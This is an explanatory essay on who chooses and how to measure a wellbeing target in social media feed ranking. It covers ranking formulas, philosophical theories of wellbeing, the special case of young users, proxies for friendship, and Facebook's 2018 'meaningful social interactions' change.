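# Who chooses a recommender's wellbeing target: paternalism, consent and young users

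## How a feed is ranked and where a wellbeing target enters

A recommender is software that selects and orders the items a user sees, such as posts on Instagram or videos on YouTube. Early recommenders, in the 1990s, asked people to rate what they read and used the ratings of similar people to predict what each would like next. Most people would not keep rating things, according to Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement*, an account of a 2020 workshop, so designers used records of what people did instead. The industry calls this recorded behaviour engagement, and it includes watching, liking, commenting, sharing and coming back. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) drew on a meeting with staff from seven large platforms and report that most such platforms now rank mainly by the engagement they predict from each user.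 A feed that depends on data about the individual user is called a personalised feed.

Engagement is a loose proxy for what users value, which is harder to record. A Stanford-led team compared the feeds of 715 American users of X with those users' answers to a questionnaire about their values. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that posts at odds with a user's values were more likely to reach the algorithmic feed than posts in line with them. The researchers suspect this is because people reply to what angers them. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, but the algorithm seemed to learn a good deal from them, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The study was observational and used data from autumn 2024, so the explanation is less certain than the mismatch.

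One response is to rank partly for the user's long-term good. A wellbeing target is the state that designers want the ranking to bring about in the user, such as less anxiety. Software cannot observe anxiety directly, so designers need a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target. The usual candidate is a survey answer.

### The stages of a feed

Ranking cuts a large pool of items down to one ordered list. Moehring, Cooper and colleagues (2025) describe the typical sequence in *Better Feeds*. The platform first removes items that break its rules. A fast, crude process then picks candidates from what may be billions of items. Slower models score each candidate, and a last pass adjusts the order, for instance to stop one source from filling the screen.

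Companies rank feeds in different ways. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, updated in June 2026, the main Instagram feed starts with posts from accounts the user follows, excluding those that break the rules. A light model keeps about 700, and the system then scores about 500 and shows them in order of score. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that X's published code gathers about 1,700 posts for the "For You" feed, from accounts the user follows and others, and filters them both before and after scoring.

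The models predict users' behaviour. Meta's list of predictions includes how likely the user is to skip a post, how long they will look at it, whether they will send it to someone privately, and how likely the first post is to keep them in the feed for the rest of the session. X named fifteen actions in the documentation it released in May 2026. Liking, replying and following the author count in a post's favour, while blocking, muting and reporting count against it.

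### The score

To rank items in a list, a recommender has to combine its predictions about each item into one number, usually a weighted sum. The formula Meta (2023) published for Instagram's Explore page multiplies the probability of a click by one weight and the probability of a like by another, adds them, subtracts a weighted probability that the user will ask to see less, and treats the other predictions similarly. Meta's engineers call the result "our approximation of the value that each media brings to a user." Working formulas are longer, often with hundreds of extra terms and adjustments, but the core is the same.

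Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, distinguish predicted probabilities from weights. A predicted probability is a forecast that can be checked against the user's behaviour, whereas a weight is "a judgment made by the platform". In the algorithm that X published in 2023, a predicted reply had a weight of 13.5, a repost 1 and a like 0.5. In August 2026 X published new weights, with the reply reduced to 5. X could not determine from forecasts which figure was right until someone had said what the weights were for.

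To illustrate the arithmetic, suppose a feed predicts whether the user will finish the video (weight 0.8) and whether the user will comment (weight 0.2). Post A is a friend's party photos, shown as a short video. Post B is a peer's account of living with anxiety. Post C is a comedy clip.

| Post | Chance of finishing | Chance of commenting | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, party photos | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50 |
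| B, living with anxiety | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.40 |
| C, comedy clip | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.60 |

The user sees C, then A, then B. To make wellbeing count, the designers add a term:

score = Σ (wᵢ × pᵢ) + λ × b

Here pᵢ is the predicted probability of action i, such as finishing the video, wᵢ is the weight on that action, and Σ sums over every action the platform predicts. The predicted benefit, b, is a model's estimate of how far this post will move the proxy for this user, and it is negative if the model predicts harm. λ (lambda) sets how much benefit counts relative to engagement.

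When λ is zero, the order doesn't change. The account of anxiety overtakes the comedy clip only if λ times the difference in their benefit scores exceeds 0.20, the gap in engagement. For the party photos, the threshold is 0.10. So a company could announce a wellbeing target, measure it honestly, and set λ so low that no post ever changes place. The values of b matter just as much, and people who define benefit differently will give these three posts different values.

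Feeds already use terms of this kind for other targets. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of viewers how well a video matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers train a model to predict everyone else's answer and add the prediction to the final ranking formula, where a high value modestly boosts a video and a low one demotes it. In tests with more than 10 million users, high ratings rose by 5.4% and total engagement by 5.2%. Meta also judges success partly by retention, meaning whether people return to the app. This is therefore a better measure of interest, which is different from wellbeing. A 13-year-old could find that a video matches their interests exactly and feel worse for having watched it.

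A feed can add a post's predicted benefit, b, to its score or use it as a gate. In a sum, a post with a negative b can still top the feed if it is engaging enough. A gate holds back any post whose predicted benefit falls below some floor. Li and Gao compared the two approaches in a simulation of X's 2023 algorithm, where the aim was to limit posts from unreliable sources and the gate tested for predicted replies and quotations. Changing the weights did little and sometimes made the problem worse, while the gate shifted exposure away from the unreliable sources with no loss of engagement. This simulated result about misinformation is at most suggestive for wellbeing, but it does show that the form of the rule can matter as much as the numbers in it.

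### Five choices

Nobody can fill in b and λ without settling five things:

1. Which state of the user counts? Less anxiety and closer friendships are both plausible targets, and a feed that serves one may not serve the other.
2. Which proxy measures it?
3. Over what period? A post can cheer someone up tonight and do nothing for them, or some harm, by the end of the school year.
4. For whom? The term can apply to every user or only to some, with one value of λ or several. Cunningham and colleagues give the case of diet videos, which may be fine for many people and bad for someone with an eating disorder.
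5. At what cost in engagement? This is the choice of λ.

A company might try to get around the list by aiming only to avoid harm. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, doubt that it can. Most AI systems optimise some set of metrics, and a rule about what to leave out gives no guidance on how to order what remains. In the formula above, a company that adds no benefit term has in effect set λ to zero, so it has also decided to give up nothing for that benefit.

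The choice of proxy is easy to confuse with the choice of target, but the two are separate, as another Meta system shows. To decide which friends' reactions to display on a video, Facebook asks randomly selected users whether they feel close to a connection in real life, and trains a model on the answers. That measure could serve a target of healthy friendship. But in Meta's *Friend bubbles enhancing social discovery on Facebook Reels* (2026), engineers explain that they added a ranking objective for these videos to maximise overall video engagement, with adjustable weights that trade social interaction against it.

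### Who makes the choices now

Company staff make all five choices, at different levels. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four places where a platform can set an objective: the headline goals of the company or a team, team goals that run for six to twelve months, the tests used to decide whether to launch a new feature, and the ranking formula.

Choosing which state of the user to target is part of setting the headline goals, so senior management presumably makes that choice. Facebook's best-known attempt at a wellbeing target came in 2017 and 2018, when it changed several of its recommenders to favour "meaningful social interactions". Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, describe that phrase as an explicit proxy for wellbeing. They also object that designers fix the problems they and their social circles can see, which privileges the designers' own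 moral views, and that designers have seldom involved users in such decisions.

Researchers and data scientists choose the proxies. Meta (2025) writes that its data scientists belong to product teams, are accountable for product outcomes and work one to one with product managers. Those who word the survey questions also have some say over the target, because answers shift with the wording. Cunningham and colleagues note that a team can try out wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

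The length of a test often determines the period measured. Launch experiments typically run for one or two weeks, which is short even by the companies' own standards. When Facebook took some quality terms out of the ranking for a random group of users, their activity was slightly higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube demoted "trashy" videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it had recovered and was still rising. In both cases, a two-week test would probably have been misleading about the long-term effect, and these tests measured only usage. Moehring and colleagues add that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. They want platforms to keep a comparison group outside each design change for at least 12 months.

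Which users a wellbeing target affects depends heavily on the default, the setting a user has until someone changes it. Platform staff at the Partnership on AI workshop said only one or two percent of their users ever adjust a control. Cunningham and colleagues cite internal Meta figures from a Massachusetts court case, in which 0.72% of users hid the count of likes on posts when they had to opt in, while 35% kept it hidden when that was the default. That is nearly fifty times as many people, although most users still reversed the default once it bothered them.

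How much engagement a feed gives up for wellbeing depends on numbers that a product team can change quickly. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, wrote in August 2026 that angry replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts that draw people in by making them angry. Bier told users, as quoted by 404 Media, that the team had multiplied the reply prediction by fifteen for posts by friends the month before, and that ragebait fell by an order of magnitude. At Meta, engineers can use an optimisation program to search for good weights. Meta explains that staff give the program a goal metric and set limits on how far other metrics may fall. If wellbeing were the goal, staff would set the permitted loss of engagement as one of those limits.

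People outside the company can see little of this. X has published more of its code than most platforms, but Bekavac and Mayer found 13 points in the 2025 release where the running system relies on a model, service, list or setting that is not public. The parts that filter and rank posts were among the hardest to inspect.

Company employees make these choices, but that does not settle who is entitled to choose the state, the proxy, the period, the people and what to give up in exchange, or on what grounds. An adult user has an obvious competing claim. For a minor, which in most laws means a person under 18, parents and the state also have claims, and the young person's own claim is presumably stronger at 17 than at 13. Moehring and colleagues recommend that platforms set minors' feeds by default to serve "long-term value", defined by the user's own considered preferences and aspirations.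 Where platforms know too little about what that value is, they recommend a feed without personalisation. Someone still has to decide what those preferences and aspirations are for a 13-year-old, and whether they should prevail when a parent, a legislature or the company disagrees.

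## The theories of a good life that a target can rest on

A platform could object that it needs no account of what is good for anyone, because it records what people watch and like and gives them more of it. On this view, the feed is neutral and reflects choices users have already made. The same view has figured in American litigation. It is appealing, particularly when the alternative is a company deciding what is good for a 13-year-old.

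As a defence of the feed, though, the argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that behaviour reveals preference, so someone who finished a video wanted to see it. The second is that people's lives go better when they get what they want. Economists call a preference inferred from choices a revealed preference. In Tech Policy Press' *It's time to rethink the assumptions that guide the design of tech*, a group of economists argue that engagement metrics implicitly depend on this idea. Researchers do much the same when they test recommenders, since the usual accuracy measures treat behaviour as the ground truth about satisfaction, according to *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026).

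Khosrowi and Beck (2026), in *Like It or Not*, attack both links. Researchers commonly describe a recommender as a system that estimates people's preferences to find items that are good for them. That description implies a moral justification, that recommenders are good because they improve people's welfare, with welfare measured by how well their preferences are satisfied. Khosrowi and Beck argue that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and so no explicit theory of which preferences bear on welfare. Some clearly don't, since a person can want a stranger to recover from an illness and be no better off when it happens. Researchers rely instead on old economic theories that behavioural science and philosophy have since undermined. If Khosrowi and Beck are right, the usual justification fails, but recommenders could still be good for their users.

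The link from behaviour to preference also depends on which behaviour a platform counts. In the Stanford-led study of X described earlier, *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) correlated each person's stated values with the values expressed in the posts that person acted on. Among Democrats the average correlation was 0.41 for reposts and −0.07 for replies, and among Republicans it was 0.28 and 0.06. These figures come from only 961 actions by 149 people, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Still, a platform that learns from reposts would probably infer different preferences for the same person than one that learns from replies.

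### A model of users who act against their own preferences

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) introduces a mathematical model of a feed with the example of a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of crisps. The host can't tell from this whether to refill the bowl, because the guest may love crisps or may be hoping that someone will take them away. In the model, the platform wants only to make its users better off but can observe only their behaviour, so any harm comes from misreading users rather than from greed.

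Each user consists of two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves straight on to the next one. System 2 looks ahead, but it gets to decide whether to leave only when the current item has no pull on system 1. The model has four quantities:

- v is the average value of an item to system 2.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could be doing.
- q is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more.
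- p is the chance that an item pulls system 1 on to the next. The authors call this "moreishness".

While system 2 still wants content, the session lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the user gains v − W from each. After that system 1 may keep the user there for another p/(1 − p) items, and each of those costs W. Adding the two phases together gives:

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

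expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected utility is below zero, system 2 foresees this and the user stays away. To see what the platform is up against, set v at 1.5 and W at 1:

| Feed | q | p | Average session | Utility to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed | 4/5 | 0 | 5 items | 2.5 |
| Same interest, more moreish | 4/5 | 2/3 | 7 items | 0.5 |
| Longer-lasting interest | 6/7 | 0 | 7 items | 3.5 |

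Both changes lengthen the session from five items to seven. A platform that measures only session length can't tell which change it made, and neither could a well-meaning outsider who built a browser plug-in to re-rank the feed using the same data. If moreishness keeps rising, the average session peaks at 7.5 items, where the user's utility is zero, and any further rise makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that when only moreishness varies, the feed with the highest engagement leaves the user with no net benefit.

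In the model, items that are more moreish may also be more valuable. Engagement and utility can then rise together until the added value no longer makes up for the extra time that system 2 did not want to spend. Maximising engagement therefore isn't always harmful, but it lowers utility when the additional engagement comes mostly from impulse.

The proof concerns a simplified user who meets a stream of items of the same general quality, and it doesn't establish how often real feeds go wrong in this way. It does show that even a platform with good intentions can't safely infer welfare from engagement. But the model doesn't supply a theory of welfare. Kleinberg and colleagues stipulate that system 2's preferences are the person's actual ones, and someone who thinks unplanned enjoyment is a large part of a good life could reasonably disagree.

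### What people say they want to see

A platform can also ask people what they want. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared such answers with the ranking on Twitter (now X) in February 2023. They recruited 806 American adults and used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants then went through all the tweets in random order and reported how each one made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

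Overall, people rated the algorithm's choices slightly higher than the newest tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, but for political tweets they rated the algorithm's choices 0.18 standard deviations lower. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger (0.47) and more hostility to the other political side (0.24). They left readers angrier (0.27), though also a little happier (0.12). The evidence that engagement ranking departs from users' stated preferences is therefore mainly about political tweets.

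The researchers also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets, out of roughly twenty, that the person most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement feed, but nearly all the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Milli and colleagues caution that a platform could draw on far more than twenty tweets and might find civil posts from the other side that people would welcome. Their sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users overall and included nobody under 18.

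Asking people what they want may correct mistakes in inferring their preferences from their behaviour. But it doesn't settle whether it is good for someone to read only attacks on their opponents, even if they sincerely want to. To answer that, a designer needs a view of what welfare is.

### Hedonism

Philosophers use "wellbeing" to mean what is ultimately good for a person, as opposed to what is useful as a means to something else. They usually divide theories of wellbeing into hedonist, desire and objective list theories, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*.

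Hedonists hold that wellbeing is the balance of pleasure over pain. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian, measured pleasures and pains by how long they last and how intense they are. A feed designed on this view would promote whatever leaves people feeling best over their lives as a whole. Of the three posts in the earlier example, it would probably rank the comedy clip first, unless that clip led people to watch forty more and feel miserable the next morning. The designers would need to ask people often how they feel, including long after they close the app, and make some estimate of how they would have felt otherwise.

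The best-known objection to hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine. The machine gives you any experiences you like, such as writing a great novel, and you never know that they aren't real. Nozick thought that plugging in for life would be a big mistake, which suggests that people care about more than how their lives feel. A feed raises a milder version of the problem. If it could give a lonely teenager the feeling of having close friends without the friends, a hedonist would have to count that as a complete success, at least while the feeling lasted.

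Hedonists can reply that our intuition against the experience machine helps us get pleasure. People who aim directly at their own pleasure tend to get less of it than people absorbed in games or books. So we may be happier if we believe that such activities matter in themselves, even if only the pleasure does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the dispute as unresolved and warns against dismissing hedonism because of the experience machine alone.

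### Desire satisfaction

According to desire theories, a person's life goes well to the extent that they get what they want. Nozick's experience machine is less of a problem for these theories, because someone who wants to write a novel doesn't get what they want by hallucinating that they wrote one. Desire theories became dominant with the rise of welfare economics, as economists found pleasure hard to measure and choices easy to observe. The neutrality argument uses a desire theory to link preference to welfare.

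In the simplest desire theory, only a person's present desires count. A feed could serve them using the data that platforms already have, plus a few controls and surveys. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an adolescent who, furious that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, wants at that moment to kill himself. It is implausible that fulfilling this desire would make his life go best.

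Derek Parfit showed that adding up satisfied desires over a whole life doesn't solve the problem. He imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong craving every morning, and that is free and always available. An addict would satisfy thousands of desires but would seem to have gained nothing. A feed that created a habit and then satisfied it would also score well by this measure.

One solution is to give priority to global desires, which are desires about one's life as a whole, such as the desire not to be an addict. Designers would then have to ask people about their aims rather than about individual posts. For a user who wants to keep up with old friends, the party photos would rank higher. A Happier Lives Institute working paper argues that theories equating wellbeing with life satisfaction are really global desire theories. If so, a company that uses a life-satisfaction survey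 as its proxy for wellbeing has sided with global desire theories, perhaps without realizing it.

People can also form global desires in ignorance. A young man brought up in a monastery may choose to remain a monk because he has no idea what other lives are like. Informed desire theorists therefore count what a person would want if they knew all the relevant facts. Platforms can't observe these hypothetical desires. They could make estimates from people who have tried the alternatives, or ask users again after they have had time to reflect, but the results would still be guesses.

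The informed version also has a limit that matters for any feed designed around users' "considered preferences". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person must actually have the desire in order to benefit. Showing chemistry posts to a user who doesn't want them, but would if fully informed, satisfies no desire of theirs. A designer who says the posts benefit the user anyway has moved to an objective theory, and is using hypothetical desires only to find out what is good.

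The deepest objection is that desire theorists have the explanation backwards. We want to write a great novel because we think it worth doing, and wanting to write it doesn't make it worth doing. A desire theorist can reply that this describes how wanting feels but leaves open what makes the novel good for its author. Some desire theorists also accept the odd results of their view. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who, knowing all her options, wants above all to count blades of grass. These theorists say that counting grass is the best life for her if she really is informed and isn't suffering from some neurosis.

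### Objective lists

Objective list theorists hold that some things, such as friendship and knowledge, are good for people whether or not they enjoy or want them. A feed based on such a list would promote party photos if they helped keep a friendship going, and an account of living with anxiety if readers learned from it. Its designers would need to find out what happened to people's friendships and what people learned. Reports of mood or satisfaction would not be enough.

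Critics call these theories elitist, since someone other than the user seems to be deciding what is good for them. One reply is a hybrid theory, in which an item on the list benefits a person only if they also enjoy or want it. A feed built on a hybrid theory would have to check that each post offers something on the list and that the user enjoys or wants it. Another reply is to put autonomy on the list, so that running your own life is part of a good life.

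A theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications. Someone can hold a highly elitist view of what is good for people and also believe that nobody may impose it on them. So whether friendship is good for a user who doesn't want it is a separate question from whether a company may rank content to promote it anyway.

Objective list theorists still have to decide what goes on the list. They can rely only on their considered judgement, but so can hedonists and desire theorists when they defend their own starting points.

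### Eudaimonic accounts

Eudaimonia, Aristotle's Greek word for living well, is usually translated as happiness or flourishing. Eudaimonic theorists hold that people live well by developing and exercising human capacities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a kind of objective list theory. Many of its defenders are perfectionists, who hold that the things on the list are good for us because they perfect human nature.

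Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, is an account of a good life that researchers can test. It is based on three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting from your own values and interests), competence (being effective at what you do) and relatedness (closeness to other people). A feed built on it would favour posts that lead someone to practise a skill or arrange to meet a friend. It would also have to leave people feeling that they, not the app, had decided how to spend the evening. Its designers would need users' reports on how well all three needs are met and some record of what users do away from the screen.

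Aristotle argued that the human good lies in reasoning well, because reasoning is the characteristic activity of human beings. Critics object that he confused being a good example of a human being with having a life that is good for the person living it. His defenders reply that his portraits of virtuous and vicious lives support the conclusion without that argument. Self-determination theorists can offer evidence that people whose needs are met feel better, but a hedonist would accept that evidence too and say that feeling better is what matters.

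In *Faith in the Algorithm, Part 2*, Rodriguez and Watkins (2009) proposed building recommenders on such a theory. They argued that recommenders already affect moral development by influencing which books people read and whom they meet, and that designers should do this deliberately, with "eudaemonic systems" covering work, friends, education and places to live. Such a system would need linked data from every part of a person's life and a record of how each thing raised or lowered that person's wellbeing. The most ambitious kind would meet needs before the person felt them, and users would then "take on faith that the algorithm knows what is best for them".

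Having software compute a person's path to flourishing conflicts with the theory it is meant to serve. Rodriguez and Watkins write that people flourish by actively meeting their needs, and someone following a computed path does less of that. They note that people have always relied on family and friends for guidance, but people can't argue with software in the same way they can argue with a friend. Brown (2025) argues in *Recommended Selves* that recommenders affect people's capacity to be their authentic selves. If that capacity is part of flourishing, a eudaimonic feed that guides people too effectively could reduce the flourishing it targets.

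The theories often support the same target. A hedonist wants less anxiety because anxiety is unpleasant, a desire theorist because most people want to be rid of it, and a list theorist because anxiety can keep people from their friends. But the theories can differ on whether a particular post benefits a user. Suppose that the peer's account of living with anxiety makes a user uneasy and brings no relief later, but the user wanted to understand the condition and now does. The predicted benefit, b, is then negative for a hedonist but positive for a desire theorist or a list theorist.

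### Why children may need a different theory

Most philosophers think a single theory of wellbeing applies to everyone, but some defend one theory for adults and another for children. Western News' *Tiny happy people faring well* (2015) sets out a theory for children, on which they fare well when they are happy in valuable relationships, intellectual activity and play, especially unstructured play. The theory is a hybrid because neither happiness nor these activities are enough alone.

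Desire theories are probably the hardest to extend to children. Global desires are about the shape of a whole life, and a 13-year-old may have few settled ones. It is also unclear what a 13-year-old's informed desires would be. A child who knew everything an adult knows about work, love and regret would be a different sort of person, whose wishes may be a poor guide to what is good for the actual child. Both problems are presumably smaller at 17. *When Preference Is Not Enough* (Ungruh, Bellogin and colleagues, 2026) argues that researchers should evaluate children's recommenders by more than preference.

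Hedonism and objective lists avoid this difficulty but raise another, which is how much childhood should count in itself. On one influential view, childhood is a predicament, valuable only as preparation for adulthood. Gheaus (2015), in *The ‘Intrinsic Goods of Childhood’ and the Just Society*, traces this view to the belief that children lack the rationality that gives adults their full moral status. The view has the harsh implication that success in adulthood can fully make up for a tedious or stressful childhood.

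Gheaus rejects the predicament view and cites the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who argues that young children are better than adults at learning and imagining, while adults are better at carrying things out. In a thought experiment, the philosopher Samantha Brennan asks whether it would be rational to take a pill that could turn newborns into adults at once. People who say no presumably think that childhood has some value of its own.

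Philosophers have suggested that some goods, such as play, unstructured time and a sense of being carefree, may belong to childhood alone. Gheaus thinks these are good for adults too, but that they come more easily to children and help them develop, so an adult can't simply make up for having missed them. We may also owe them to children but not to adults, who are free to pursue them or not.

For a feed, the dispute affects both the target and the period over which designers measure it. On the predicament view, the best feed for a 13-year-old is the one that produces the best adult, and an hour of silliness counts only if it teaches something. If childhood has goods of its own, an enjoyable hour with friends counts even if it has no lasting effect. Whether scrolling is play or takes time away from it is a separate question. Brennan argues that we need to know how to weigh the goods of childhood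 against preparation for adulthood, and gives the example of letting children experience failure so that they become resilient. A feed that hid every upsetting post might make a child's year more pleasant but leave them less capable as an adult. Most of the examples in this literature suit young children better than teenagers, and it isn't obvious how much weight the goods of childhood should have at 17.

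### Whether a chronological feed avoids the choice

A company that finds this too contentious might show posts from followed accounts, newest first. Such a feed makes no predictions and has no weights to set.

A chronological feed still affects what people see. Frequent posters take up more of the screen, and a close friend's news from this morning may be far down the feed by evening. In the Twitter experiment, switching to the newest tweets would have reduced anger but also shown people slightly fewer of the tweets they said they wanted. The algorithm can also still influence a chronological feed. Milli and colleagues point out that people tend to follow accounts the algorithm has shown them, and that writers may have learned to produce what it rewards.

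There is still a good argument for the chronological feed. Epstein and colleagues found that posts from the accounts people followed matched their stated values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30, while the algorithm's choices tended to conflict with those values (−0.15). Following someone is a more deliberate act than replying in anger, but preferring the chronological feed for that reason still means taking a view about which preferences deserve respect.

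According to *Algorithmic neutrality* (2023), a system is neutral only if no values other than its own aim affect its results. A feed that aims to put the newest posts first, and does only that, comes close. But somebody still had to choose that aim, and the article concludes that neutrality is in itself neither good nor bad. Political philosophers make a related distinction about governments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains that those who want the state to be neutral between ideas of the good life usually want its reasons not to depend on any one of those ideas, and don't require its effects to be neutral.

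Every feed very likely affects its users' welfare, though perhaps only slightly, because people see only part of what is available and the order determines which part. But not every feed's designer endorses a theory of welfare. A designer may want revenue, or a system that is cheap to run. Another may think that people are entitled to see what they signed up for, whether or not it is good for them, and that view doesn't require a theory of wellbeing.

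A company can truthfully say that it has no theory of the good life, but its feed may still do harm, and the company is still responsible for effects it could foresee. Critics can't infer a hidden theory from those effects alone. The company does need at least part of a theory once it claims that the feed is good for its users or adds a term for predicted benefit to the score. Even if its staff have never read any philosophy and stick to targets that most theories support, they still have to decide whether to score the post about living with anxiety as positive or negative.

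## How healthy friendship and reduced anxiety become numbers

A company that wants its feed to bring about healthy friendships and less anxiety needs a proxy for each. Stray and colleagues reviewed changes that companies have made to working recommenders and found a common sequence. Designers name a concept, such as "healthy conversation", and build a procedure that finds instances of it, usually a model trained on labels from paid workers or on users' behaviour and survey answers. They then adjust the ranking so that people see more or less of whatever the procedure finds, which means that its mistakes also affect what people see.

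In psychology, construct validity is how well a measure captures the concept it is meant to measure. A measure of friendship should agree with other measures of friendship, including the friends' own reports. It shouldn't mostly track something else, such as how outgoing people are or how much they use the app. It should also predict what friendship normally leads to, such as having someone to turn to in a bad week. A measure that passes these checks for adults can still fail them for 13-year-olds.

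### Measures of friendship

A platform already records how many contacts a user has and how often they exchange messages. It can ask users how close they feel to someone, as Facebook does. It could also look for signs of conflict, such as blocking, or estimate from phone locations how much time friends spend together offline.

These measures can give different results for the same people. A 13-year-old might eat lunch every day with the same three classmates and rarely message them, because they have already talked. A 17-year-old might play a game most nights with a friend abroad whom they have never met. The older one has the stronger friendship if it is measured by how often friends interact online, but no friendship at all if it is measured by time together offline. Both might say they feel very close to their friends, and neither would gain much from a longer list of contacts.

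The numbers can also improve for bad reasons. Two people who are falling out may message each other all night. Friends may have no conflict because they get on well, because one always gives way, or because they have stopped speaking.

Psychologists usually measure adolescent friendships with questionnaires. The Friendship Qualities Scale, which William Bukowski, Betsy Hoza and Michel Boivin published in 1994, has 23 statements about a particular friend. Respondents rate how true each one is, and their answers give scores for companionship, help, security, closeness and conflict. Jeffrey Parker and Steven Asher's 1993 questionnaire has a separate score for how easily the friends make up after a quarrel, so an argument doesn't always count as a failure. A company could put such questions to a sample of users and check whether a simpler measure, such as message counts, gives similar results.

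A teenager can score well on these scales because of one excellent friendship and still be unwelcome in every group at school, and a teenager with no friends has nobody to rate. The score also reflects only one friend's view of the friendship.

Friendships that exist only online will score badly on the 1994 scale's statement about going to each other's houses, however much the two friends rely on each other. That could matter a lot to a gay teenager in a small town, or to a teenager too ill to leave home. A company could drop the statement, but it would need evidence that the shortened scale still measures the quality of a friendship. It would also lose one way of noticing that its feed had replaced time together in person with messages.

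A closer friendship is also not always healthier in every respect. In a 2007 study of 813 pupils, Amanda Rose and colleagues looked at co-rumination, or going over problems with a friend again and again. Among girls, more co-rumination predicted both better friendships and more symptoms of anxiety and depression six months later. Among boys, it predicted better friendships but no rise in symptoms. If co-rumination causes these changes, a feed that encouraged it could improve friendships while increasing anxiety, at least among girls.

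### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's 2018 News Feed change is the best-documented attempt to turn relationships into a ranking score. In *Bringing People Closer Together*, Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. His examples were a friend asking for advice, a friend planning a trip, and a news article that prompted a lot of discussion. Facebook would not count posts that goaded people into commenting as meaningful, and would continue to demote them.

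The link to wellbeing came from research on how people use social media. *Aligning AI Optimization to Community Well-Being* (Stray, 2020) traces the argument through Facebook's public posts. Company researchers wrote that interacting with people you care about can be beneficial, whereas passively watching may make you feel worse. Mark Zuckerberg then announced the change in a post where he first discussed wellbeing, then switched to "meaningful social interactions" as the goal for product teams. Facebook told investors that it would count interactions on and off the platform that a survey panel reported as meaningful. Stray points out that any effect on wellbeing happened outside the app, where this system could not observe it.

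The argument was already weaker than it looked. According to a review that Facebook's researchers cited, when active use predicts wellbeing, it seems to do so by making people feel connected and building social ties. A comment that connects nobody may not have this benefit, but it still counts as active use.

Internal documents later revealed the numbers. Facebook put together the first version in just over a month, according to Metz's *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*. It surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. It also used experiments, in which some posts got slightly more likes and others slightly more comments, to predict how many new posts people would write in response. The experiments were about keeping people posting, which is a business goal as much as a social one.

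The resulting scale gave 1 point for a like, 5 for a reaction emoji or a reshare without text, 15 for a reply to an event invitation, and 30 for a "significant" comment, message or reshare. A comment was significant if it had at least five different tokens, which are roughly words. Facebook could then multiply the points by a number that depended on the users' relationship, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers.

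On this scale, a six-word insult from a stranger earned 30 × 0.3 = 9 points, while a like from a friend, counted in full, earned 1. The survey had found that people cared more about who interacted with them than about the type of interaction. Yet the type could change the points by a factor of 30, and the multiplier for strangers changed them by a factor of only about three. Many respondents had also said they placed little value on reshares of their posts, but a reshare with a few words of text could earn 30 points.

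The reaction emojis show how a reasonable guess can go wrong. Facebook counted each one as five likes because it took them as a sign that a post had made a greater emotional impression (Nieman Lab, 2021). But anger is also an emotional impression, and at first the angry face earned as many points as the heart. Jenna Burrell, research director of the nonprofit Data & Society, objected that Facebook's survey did not appear to cover what people had written in their posts and comments.

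Facebook had a second reason for the change. Comments, likes and reshares had fallen through 2017, and *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that people inside the company feared users might eventually stop using Facebook. The change addressed this problem fairly well, slowing the fall in comments and, in tests, mostly increasing the number of daily users. Users also benefited somewhat, because they found posts from close connections more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances.

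The same documents contain serious criticism of the change. When data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in summer 2018, many said their feeds had got worse. The scientists concluded that the weight on reshares was amplifying angry voices. Jonah Peretti, head of the publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that BuzzFeed's most divisive posts were doing best, including a list mocking white people that drew 16,000 comments. One Polish party estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from half to 80%.

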